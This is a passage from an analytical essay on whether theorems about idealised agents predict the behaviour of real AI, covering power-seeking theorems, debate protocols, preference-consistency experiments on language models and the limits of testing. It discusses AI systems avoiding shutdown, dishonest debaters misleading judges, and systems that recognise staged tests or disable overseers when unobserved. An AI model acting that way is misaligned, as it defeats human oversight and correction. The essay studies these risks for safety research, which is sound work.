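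A more recent paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities and does not pursue goals. It makes an explicit bridging claim that the training problem has a single optimal solution and that more computing power makes the system more likely to approach it closely. A unique solution avoids the ambiguity in "approximating AIXI", but only once the designers have fixed a prior over theories. The proposal still needs a bound on how much error remains at a given level of computing power, particularly for questions unlike those in training.

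### Power-seeking

Many researchers worry that AI systems would seek power whatever their goals, because power helps with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) proves a version of this claim for Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state. A policy determines what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward.

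A hypothetical robot can go to room A, go to room B or shut down, and it stays forever in the state it chooses. There are six ways to assign rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to the three states. In four of them, an optimal robot avoids shutdown because a room has the highest reward. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of cases.

The general theorem concerns a choice between two sets of long-run outcomes, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. Among all the ways of distributing any given set of rewards across states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. If arbitrary rewards for states replace the usual scoring, most arrangements make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, because there are thousands of ways to continue and only one immediate "game over".

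"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state roughly as the average reward an optimal agent can get from there, over many possible reward functions. If rewards are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a robot stuck in one state gets ½ on average. A robot that can choose between two such states gets ⅔, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

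The theorem counts arrangements of rewards. To turn these counts into probabilities about real systems, we need to know how likely people are to choose each arrangement. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The counts also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the robot can shut down in any of ten positions and the modeller treats these as ten states, ten of the twelve final states are shutdowns, and most arrangements favour shutting down.

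A forecast also depends on trained systems resembling optimal policies. Turner and colleagues say their results cover only optimal policies in finite models, and they offer the bridging claim as an expectation rather than a result: "we expect the key conclusions to generalize". A revised version of the paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, adds that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals reasonably well in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, but not in others.

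Turner later became much more critical of this work, calling optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment and regretting the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking theorems. He still thought the theorems might apply to a system that plans internally towards its own goals, rather than one that has merely been trained with rewards.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) had already tried to drop the assumption of optimality, because trained agents may not be even approximately optimal. They replaced it with *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as which outcome gets the high reward, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. Suppose the robot with three options picks at random between the two states with rewards of at least 0.5. Over the six arrangements, it shuts down a third of the time, as the optimal robot does. This result does not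 depend on how well the robot maximises reward, so the bridging claim can assume much less. The result still depends on treating all the arrangements alike.

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that power-seeking theorems do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He drops the assumption that the agent collects rewards over time and asks only how it ranks final outcomes. But he still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption", and in a footnote he doubts the coherence arguments for it.

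Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other. He treats an agent as more powerful if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. If one option leaves open every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with a randomly drawn utility function is more likely than not to choose it. He thinks this gives some support to the idea that most agents would want to survive and gain information.

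But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. His proof uses a choice like this one. With four possible outcomes, an agent can gain either the power to rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or the power to raise one outcome's probability to ½, leaving the others at ⅙ each.

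| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | ⅚ |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | ⅓ | ½ |

The two agents want different kinds of power, so an observer who does not know which agent she faces cannot predict its choice.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception, because no expected utility maximiser would prefer another situation to it. Tarsney adds that expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. His result is therefore more informative about a future system with a good chance of nearly unlimited control than about one of many competitors, for which seeking power is risky.

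Because of that continuity, the result does not depend on the ideal of absolute power, but it does not cover agents that only roughly maximise expected utility. A forecast would need a separate argument about those agents and evidence that their goals resemble random ones. Tarsney does not claim to provide either, and says that future agents might have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

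### Debate between perfect players

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which has won, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth.

Their main theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Such a judge can solve only fairly easy problems on its own, but with two debaters who play optimally, it can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

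Suppose, for example, that the judge must decide whether White can force a win in a board game within forty moves, counting both players' moves, with thirty choices at each move. There are about 10⁵⁹ possible games, far too many for the judge to examine. Instead, Alice claims that White can win and plays White, Bob plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. If White can force a win, Alice will win by playing perfectly, whatever Bob does, and otherwise Bob will stop her if he plays perfectly.

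If Alice makes a mistake, though, the judge may get the wrong answer. A game between ordinary players is poor evidence about who would win with perfect play, and the theorem places no limit on how often imperfect debaters mislead the judge. Someone who forecasts that debate will make advanced AI honest therefore needs to claim that training brings the debaters close enough to optimal play and that human judges are enough like the algorithm.

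Later work has weakened the assumption about the debaters. Perfect play in a long game can take more time than any computer has, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2023) shows how to design debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time.

Another difficulty is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates with prime numbers. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a huge number is prime. She divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can show with a quick test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. If only one range contains a factor, both may be unable to tell which one. Under the older rules, Bob has to point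 to a false step, and a random guess would be right only one time in a million. A dishonest debater can therefore beat an honest one of equal ability.

In the new protocol, Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true, rather than having to find the false step. Alice then challenges an estimate that she thinks is wrong. If she can't tell the false claim from the true ones either, she can't exploit his estimates. Under certain conditions, an honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as the opponent.

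One of these conditions is stability, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer much. A million-step argument that fails if any one step is false is not stable. The researchers have therefore weakened an assumption about the debaters and added one about the arguments. This is progress, because people can at least try to build arguments that don't depend on every step.

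Theorists also still use the original idealisation. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and studies how little the judge needs to read. For problems that such debates can decide, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the length adds at most a fixed number of bits. This result is useful because human time is limited, but it doesn't show that real debaters will find the arguments that make such a short check possible.

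Debate differs from the other cases because its designers can change the rules. If engineers find that trained debaters exploit a weakness in one protocol, they can adopt another, much as Smith changed the rules of his trading games. Proving a theorem about expected utility maximisers does not turn a future system into one.

### Should theory start from ideal agents?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, defended ideal models in his essay "Methodology of unbounded analysis". He advised asking first how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power. He argued that someone who cannot answer that does not yet understand what the problem is.

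In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because one move does not follow from another with certainty the way the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly, by working backwards from every possible end of the game. He estimated that a machine checking one line of play per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. In the same paper he proposed practical shortcuts, such as looking a few moves ahead and estimating how good the resulting position is. His description of perfect play made it clear what the shortcuts were supposed to approximate.

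Ngo argued against this approach in "Realism about rationality" (2018). He criticised the belief that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general, as physics describes momentum, and thought intelligence might be more like fitness in biology. Fitness is real and biologists can say useful things about it, but it depends on many details of an organism and its surroundings, and no short equation predicts which animals will thrive. If intelligence is like that, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power may be so unlike real systems that theorems about it are no guide to them.

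The chess example supports Yudkowsky's advice about how to understand a problem better than it supports forecasts. Programmers built chess machines to approximate Shannon's ideal player, but nobody writes a large language model to approximate an expected utility maximiser. Training shapes the model's behaviour, and anyone defending the bridging claim has to show that the result resembles the ideal. Ngo's comparison with fitness doesn't settle the matter either, because it is a guess about what a theory of intelligence would look like. The answer may differ for different properties of AI systems.

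Some newer theorems include their own error bounds. Levine describes one by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep performing well when someone changes their environment. An agent's *regret* is the difference between the most utility it could have got and the utility it gets. Richens and Everitt considered agents whose regret never exceeds some limit δ. They proved that, in almost all decision problems of a certain kind, an observer who knows what such an agent is trying to achieve can work out an approximate causal model of its environment from its choices. The model's error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

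For example, suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients with one form of a disease and none with the other, while treatment B cures 60% of patients with the second form and none with the first. An experimenter varies the share α of patients who have the first form and tells the agent what it is. As α rises, a perfect agent switches from B to A at α = 0.4, where 0.9α = 0.6(1 − α). An observer who sees it switch there can infer that A's cure rate is 1.5 times B's.

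If the agent is imperfect but its regret never exceeds 3 percentage points, it must switch somewhere between 0.38 and 0.42. The observer will then estimate the ratio to be between about 1.38 and 1.63.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that determine its score, which excludes most long-term plans. A later theorem by Richens, Everitt and David Abel covers agents that pursue chains of sub-goals. Its error limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of sub-goals in the chain. Neither theorem requires a perfect agent, and people can estimate an agent's regret by giving it problems whose best answers they already know.

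## Can claims about ideal agents be tested on today's AI systems?

Researchers have begun to directly test one bridging claim, that AI systems behave more like consistent goal-pursuers as they become more capable. The tests mostly use large language models, which can answer the same question thousands of times.

A system whose choices fit a single ranking of outcomes is consistent, but it pursues those outcomes only if it also acts to bring about the ones it ranks highly. Someone who always gives the same answers to a questionnaire about holidays may never book one. (When researchers write that a language model "prefers" something, they are describing a pattern in its answers, which need not involve any feeling.)

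### Choosing between pairs of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They showed 23 language models two at a time and asked which the model would prefer, A or B. They repeated each question in both orders, which gave them a probability that the model picks x over y. They then looked for a utility scale that would reproduce these probabilities. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ², and

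P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time.

The scale fitted the choices of larger models better. Preference cycles, like the one with the apple, banana and cherry, also became rarer as models got larger, and occurred in fewer than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. If large models had produced as many cycles as small ones, that would have counted against the bridging claim.

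The cycle rate is a more demanding test than the fit. Suppose a model picks apple over banana in 60% of samples, banana over cherry in 60%, and apple over cherry in 70%. Mazeika and colleagues rounded each probability to a plain preference before scoring the fit, so the ranking apple, banana, cherry would fit perfectly. But one sample of each comparison would form a cycle 22% of the time, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin toss.

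Larger models also came closer to expected utility maximisers in other ways. The value they put on a gamble was closer to the average value of its outcomes. In 20 two-step scenarios, their ranking of the starting points more closely matched their ranking of where each was likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the experimenters substituted unrealistic probabilities, so it seems to depend on what the models have learned about causes. In free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

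By one measure, however, larger models may be moving away from the ideal. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums later. As models got larger, a hyperbolic curve described their choices better, while an exponential curve, which discounts by the same fraction each month, described them worse. The researchers stress that a hyperbolic curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. But it also leads to changes of mind. Suppose a model values money n months away at 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its face value. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,300 in six months, which is worth about $813 to it. Yet it prefers $1,300 in 30 months (worth $325) to $1,000 in 24 months (worth $294), and after two years it would want to switch to the $1,000. An exponential discounter never reverses its preference in this way. The experiment did not look for such reversals.

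The method can also hide inconsistency. If a model always answers "A", whatever the options are, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent between them. Averaging is reasonable if we want to know which outcome a model ranks higher, but an ideal agent's choices wouldn't depend on the order.

### Do the preferences affect what models do?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) accepted that models give consistent answers and asked whether the models' preferences motivate anything. They used the same kind of utility scale on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. On average, the scales correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that had not been used to fit them.

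They then told each model that it was in a writing competition and that, if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome was sometimes one the model ranked highly, such as saving people of a nationality it favoured, and sometimes one it ranked low. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. Three other language models judged pairs of these texts without seeing what was at stake.

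If the preferences worked as goals, the high-ranked outcomes should have produced better writing. Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. A larger gap between the two outcomes made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

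The models could have done better. When Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal to the competition's importance, the models' text won 76.8% of the time. When they offered to fund something harmful, the text won only 40.5% of the time against text written with no stated cause.

A sceptic could reply that the competition was obviously made up, so a better essay would not have saved anyone. The effect of harmful causes is some evidence that the models took the stated consequences seriously. But developers train models not to help with harm, so these models may only have been reacting to familiar warning signs. The experiment is good evidence that a consistent ranking need not act as an incentive, but weaker evidence that the models have no goals at all. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which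 requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

The free-form questions in *Utility Engineering* don't settle the matter either, because asking a model which painting it would save is still asking it for a preference.

### Newer tests of consistency

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers scored them from 0 to 1 on several requirements of consistent choice.

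All twelve models scored 1.000 for avoiding an investment with both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative. They did much worse on the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If a model picks investment A three times as often as B, adding an investment C that is plainly worse than both should not change that ratio. It often did, and scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. The models also failed to treat identical investments alike, usually because they favoured whichever option came first.

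The table shows how three of the scores change between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. (The two Claude models also belong to different versions.)

| Smaller → larger model | No cycles | Irrelevant alternatives | Identical options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8 → 14 billion parameters | 0.957 → 0.983 | 0.644 → 0.322 | 0.014 → 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 → 70 billion parameters | 0.994 → 1.000 | 0.920 → 0.763 | 0.836 → 0.269 |
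| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.586 → 0.301 | 0.008 → 0.009 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku → 4.6 Sonnet | 0.857 → 1.000 | 0.498 → 0.503 | 0.072 → 0.000 |

Larger models had no more cycles than smaller ones, and usually fewer, which agrees with *Utility Engineering*. But in three of the four pairs, an irrelevant alternative swayed the larger model more. Four pairs are too few to establish a trend. Part of the difference may also come from how decisive the models are, because stronger preferences may allow the odds to shift further. Gemma 4 had the lowest score on irrelevant alternatives and responded most strongly to differences in return and risk. The smaller Llama model had the highest score and responded least to those differences.

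Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of investments is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, so the instability matters mainly when two options are nearly equal in value. That conclusion is reasonable for someone who wants investment advice. For the bridging claim, it means that whether a model counts as "more consistent" depends on which requirement is specified.

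*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that language models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that estimate how much a person would value something, and finds that no single stable scale in dollars could reproduce their average answers. On such a scale, if a balcony is worth $200 more than a garage and a garage is worth $100 more than a shed, the balcony must be worth $300 more than the shed.

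Afriat's index measures how far budget choices are from perfect consistency, which scores 1. But *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that inconsistent choices can also score 1 if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. The paper also suggests giving a model a fixed role, such as a particular kind of shopper, and testing for consistency within that role. This makes sense because language models can imitate many different people. But testers have to specify the role before the test. Otherwise, any inconsistency could be explained away as a change of role, just as it could be by a change of tastes.

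### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. An AI system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas one that pursues no stable goal should go wrong in different ways. They therefore gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

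*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a small model answers 11, 13, 11 and 13. Its average is 12, so its bias is 2 and bias² is 4. Each answer is 1 away from the average, so the variance is 1. Bias² and variance add up to 5, the average of the squared errors 1, 9, 1 and 9. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which here is 1/5, or 20%.

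Now suppose a larger model answers 10, 12, 10 and 12. Its bias² is 1, its variance is still 1 and its total error has fallen to 2, so its error-incoherence has risen to 50%. Error-incoherence can therefore rise because systematic errors are shrinking faster than random ones, without the model becoming more erratic.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split that works with probabilities. If the bridging claim is right, the random share of errors should fall as models get larger and stay low when they work longer.

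On every task the researchers measured, errors were more random when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Longer and shorter attempts were similarly accurate, but a larger share of the error was random in the longer ones. When they asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every sample.

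Model size had a less consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy general-knowledge questions, the random share of their errors fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the minimum, but their systematic error fell faster than their random error. The networks seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path towards it.

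Averaging E independent answers reduces random error by dividing the variance by E, but it leaves the bias unchanged. Answers from o4-mini followed this rule. For the larger model in the example, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 1 to 0.25 and the error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. But an agent acting in the world often can't average four attempts, because it can't undo the first.

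How much the split between systematic and random error reveals depends on the target used to measure error. In these tests the target was the answer the researchers wanted, which may differ from what the model is pursuing. If a system had the goal of failing a multiple-choice exam and picked a different wrong answer each time, it would achieve its goal perfectly, but most of its error would count as random. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their tasks had clear and correct objectives. They worry that if developers train systems on badly chosen objectives, systematic error could come to dominate as the systems become more capable.

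They also argue that we should not expect optimisers by default, since systems that optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. That is true, but so are surfaces with exactly zero friction among all possible surfaces. The important question is how close training brings a system to the ideal, and we can only answer it by measurement.

### Do the studies conflict?

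Most of these results are compatible, because the experimenters measured different things. A model can rank outcomes consistently when it answers with a single letter, but be inconsistent when it reasons for several pages about a hard problem. It can also rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the outcomes it ranks highest.

The researchers disagree more about interpretation. Mazeika and colleagues write that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, while Zhou and Ackerman deny that consistent preferences are evidence that those preferences affect behaviour elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman's position seems better supported for the kind of preferences both teams measured, because they tested the link by looking at models' actions, while Mazeika and colleagues mostly looked at further answers.

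The evidence supports a narrow version of the bridging claim, that larger language models produce fewer preference cycles when they answer short questions. The evidence on models so far weakly contradicts the claim for irrelevant alternatives and for the hardest questions. These studies provide almost no evidence on whether more capable models do more to pursue the outcomes they rank highly, because Zhou and Ackerman compared incentives within each model and did not examine how the effect changes with capability.

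### From today's models to far more capable ones

With the puck and the gas, experimenters could draw conclusions about the ideal case because they could independently measure how far they were from it and put a bound on the error. No one can yet do either with AI systems.

A low cycle rate, like a high score on Afriat's index, shows only that a model is close to the ideal on questions of the same kind. Zhou and Ackerman looked for a link between consistent preferences and effort and found none. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity could predict its preferences, with higher accuracy in larger models. This is evidence that the models represent the information internally, but it isn't an independent measure, because the researchers fitted the formula to the same preferences.

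Nobody knows how far a system with a given cycle rate will depart from what a theorem about ideal agents implies. The answer probably depends on the length of the task. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and never corrects one. It will complete a plan of 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, a plan of 100 steps about 37% of the time, and a plan of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. If it notices and corrects its mistakes, it may complete all three. A single figure for consistency therefore can't serve as an error bound, just as we couldn't work out how much air resistance delays a falling body without knowing the length of the fall.

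Extrapolating the trends is also difficult. Mazeika and colleagues plot many of their results against scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam where scores stop at 100%. A system far more capable than today's best would score nearly the same, so extending the trend line cannot show how that system would behave. The models' scores for avoiding cycles are also near their maximum, so better models' scores could barely differ from today's.

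The trends may also reflect how companies happened to train their models. Buchanan and Foster retrained a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the target. If preferences are this easy to change, a different training method could alter the trends. Training agents to complete long tasks may make them pursue goals more persistently than these tests revealed. Levine points out that in the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, hundreds of agents adopted a goal that another AI agent had given them. Adopting it did not require a consistent ranking of 500 outcomes.

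### What behaviour reveals about new situations

Even if a system were a perfect expected utility maximiser, its past behaviour might not reveal what it would do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out exactly how much an observer could infer. They assume that:

- the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, meaning a set of equations for how each thing affects the others;
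- the agent is *grounded*, so its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where people have observed it;
- it maximises expected utility according to its model;
- the observer can measure that utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and knows what follows from each decision in the original environment.

The observer then wants to predict the agent's choice after the environment changes. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision.

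Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the original population, two fifths of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. Doctors now want to use the AI for people who take another drug that puts everyone's blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will it choose?

The observer knows what the AI believes about the two fifths who were already at that level, but not what it believes would happen to the other three fifths if a drug moved them there. The AI might expect treatment 1 to work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of patients in the new population, and treatment 0 for anywhere between 20% and 80%. It could expect treatment 1 to do up to 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 or up to 80 points better, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot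 and colleagues construct two causal models that match all the original observations and lead to opposite decisions.

In general, if P₁ and P₀ are the original probabilities under each treatment and z is the level that the drug imposes, the smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 is

P₁(z and success) + P₀(z and failure) − 1.

Here the result is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. If the result is positive, a perfect maximiser will not choose treatment 0. Suppose instead that four fifths of patients had already been at the new level, and that treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for a quarter of them. The result would be 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.

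This formula gives an error bound. If a share s of the original cases already met the new condition, the AI's expectation for each treatment is uncertain by 1 − s. The observer can make confident predictions when s is close to 1, and none when it is close to 0. If she knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, she can't rule out any decision, however much behaviour she has seen.

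An agent that maximises only approximately is harder to predict. Bellot and colleagues assume that such an agent reliably avoids a decision only if another is better by more than a margin λ. In the example with four fifths of patients, the observer could still rule out treatment 0 if λ were 0.3, but not if it were 0.5. Other departures from the ideal also widen the range. If the medical AI's beliefs about the original population are slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, treatment 1 could look worse by about 55 points instead of 40. If the AI values something that is only correlated with what the observer measures, she can infer nothing unless she knows how strong the correlation is.

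The result is discouraging for safety tests. Suppose people want to know what a system would do if it could disable its overseers without being caught. If that opportunity almost never arose in testing, s is near zero, and good behaviour in the tests does not rule out bad behaviour later, even if the system is perfectly rational and its utility is known. The limit applies only to inferences from behaviour. An observer who also knows something about the system's causal model, or who has watched it in several different environments, can narrow the range.

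These theorems concern the same agent in a new environment. A far more capable model is a different agent, which may have other beliefs and values, so the theorems do not justify extrapolating to it from today's models. For a given system, testers can increase s by staging the situation they are worried about, but if the system can recognise a staged test, the results only add evidence about how it behaves in tests.

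## Does being untestable for now count against a claim?

Nobody can yet observe how a system far more capable than today's would behave. Some people dismiss warnings about such systems for that reason, while others point out that nobody can test the reassurances either. Probability theory settles part of this dispute.

### When no observation helps

Let H be a claim and E an observation. Bayes' rule, written for odds, is

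P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)].

The left-hand side is the odds on H after the observation, and the last fraction is the odds before it. The middle fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the observation is if H is true than if H is false.

Suppose a woman gives H a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If she observes something that is twice as likely when H is true as when it is false, the odds become 1 to 2 and the probability rises to 33%. If the observation is half as likely when H is true, the odds become 1 to 8 and the probability falls to 11%. If it is equally likely either way, she should stay at 20%.

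If every observation that people can now make has a likelihood ratio of 1, nothing they see should change their minds about H. That includes failing to find evidence for H, since they would have found none even if H were true. The lack of evidence for H is therefore no reason to believe the opposite, which has no evidence for it either.

This symmetry holds for evidence but not for falsifiability. Norton recounts an objection Hempel made to Popper, using electrons as the example. "All electrons have spin one half" is falsifiable, but its denial, "some electron has a different spin", is not falsifiable because it is an existence claim without limits. Even so, anything that makes one statement more probable makes the other less probable by the same amount.

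Without evidence, the woman is left with her prior of 20%. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot in orbit between the Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to find. Almost everyone is sure that there isn't one, because nobody had a way to put it there. A rock of the same size would be just as hard to find, but almost every astronomer would say that such a rock exists, because the solar system is full of rubble. The two claims are equally hard to test, so untestability can't be the reason to reject the teapot.

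### Two things untestability can justify

Someone who is very sure of an untested claim needs a very good argument for it. To move from 20% to 99% confidence, a person needs observations with a combined likelihood ratio of 396. Without observations, an argument has to justify that whole increase, and she shouldn't be more confident in the argument than she is in its premises. Others can therefore reasonably give an untestable claim less credence than the person who makes it does, though their credence need not be close to zero.

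It is also reasonable to be suspicious of a claim that somebody has shaped to avoid tests. Suppose that, when a test is possible, people with true claims offer one 80% of the time and people with false claims 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a missing test is then 0.2/0.6, or one third, which lowers a 50% probability that the claim is true to 25%. But if the subject allows no test, nobody can offer one, so the ratio is 1 and the missing test doesn't change the probability.

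Norton thinks unfalsifiability is useful as a symptom. It may show that a proposal has no contact with experience, as with parallel universes that never affect ours, or that its supporters are dodging results they dislike, as with dowsing. Dowsers claim to find underground water with a stick. By the twentieth century, physicists knew enough about electric, magnetic and gravitational forces to rule out any mechanism for this, and in 1911 one supporter proposed that dowsers are clairvoyant. The claims about parallel universes and dowsing both lack evidence, but only the supporters of dowsing gave other people a reason to distrust them.

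### Atoms

In the fifth century BC, Greek philosophers proposed that matter consists of atoms. For more than two thousand years, people who believed this expected to see much the same things as people who believed that matter is continuous. Norton calls atomism in this period plausible speculation, and says it would have been "ham-fisted" to class it with the spirits of nineteenth-century seances.

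In the nineteenth century, chemists used atoms to explain why elements combine in simple proportions. For example, carbon dioxide contains exactly twice as much oxygen as carbon monoxide for the same weight of carbon. By 1900 many scientists were convinced that atoms existed, but the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Ernst Mach still regarded them as a convenient fiction.

What persuaded most of the remaining doubters was Brownian motion, the ceaseless jiggling of tiny grains in water. In 1905 Einstein worked out how far a grain should wander if water molecules keep bumping into it. Along any one direction, the average of the squared distance after time t should be

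RTt / (3πηaN),

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, η the viscosity of the water, a the radius of the grain and N the number of molecules in a mole. A grain half a micrometre in radius should typically wander about 5 micrometres in thirty seconds at room temperature, and about 10 in two minutes. Anyone with a good microscope could find out whether it did.

Jean Perrin, a physicist in Paris, tested this and a related prediction from 1908 onwards. Gravity pulls grains down while molecules knock them about, so the grains should thin out with height, as air does in the atmosphere. Perrin counted grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, at four heights 30 micrometres apart. For every 100 grains at the lowest height he found 47, then 22.6, then 12, so the number roughly halved at each step.

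Air pressure halves about every 5.5 kilometres, which is about 180 million times as far. If grains and air obey the same law, a grain must weigh about 180 million times as much as an air molecule, after allowing for the buoyancy of the water. Perrin knew the size and density of his grains, so he could calculate that weight as about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. This puts the weight of an air molecule at about 4.4 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, within 10% of the modern figure.

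He also compared estimates of N from grains, the blue of the sky, radioactivity and several other sources, and most fell between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. Einstein, Perrin and others expected this agreement if molecules exist. Without molecules it would have been an extraordinary coincidence, and Ostwald changed his mind.

Perrin could test atomic theory without seeing an atom because Einstein had derived a number from it that people could check with the instruments they had. An atomist in 1850 had no test to offer, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that matter is continuous.

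Atoms are a favourable example, though, because we now know they exist. Physicists of the same period also believed that light was carried by an invisible ether, an idea later physicists abandoned. Someone who was certain in 1800 that atoms existed was right, but had no good reason to be certain.

The computer scientist Vojtech Kovarik imagines people who have lived all their lives in a bunker and know only that things fall down. One of them proposes that all objects attract each other. The proposal is true, even though it sounds stranger than "things fall down", nobody has seen two cups drift together, and they seem to have no way to check it.

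One answer to Kovarik is that the people could check the claim. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between lead balls in a closed room, using a rod hung from a thin wire. The force was well under a millionth of a newton, and the apparatus would fit in a bunker. The people just haven't thought of the experiment. Similarly, when somebody calls a claim untestable, it may be that nobody has tried hard to find a test.

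### "Functionally unfalsifiable"

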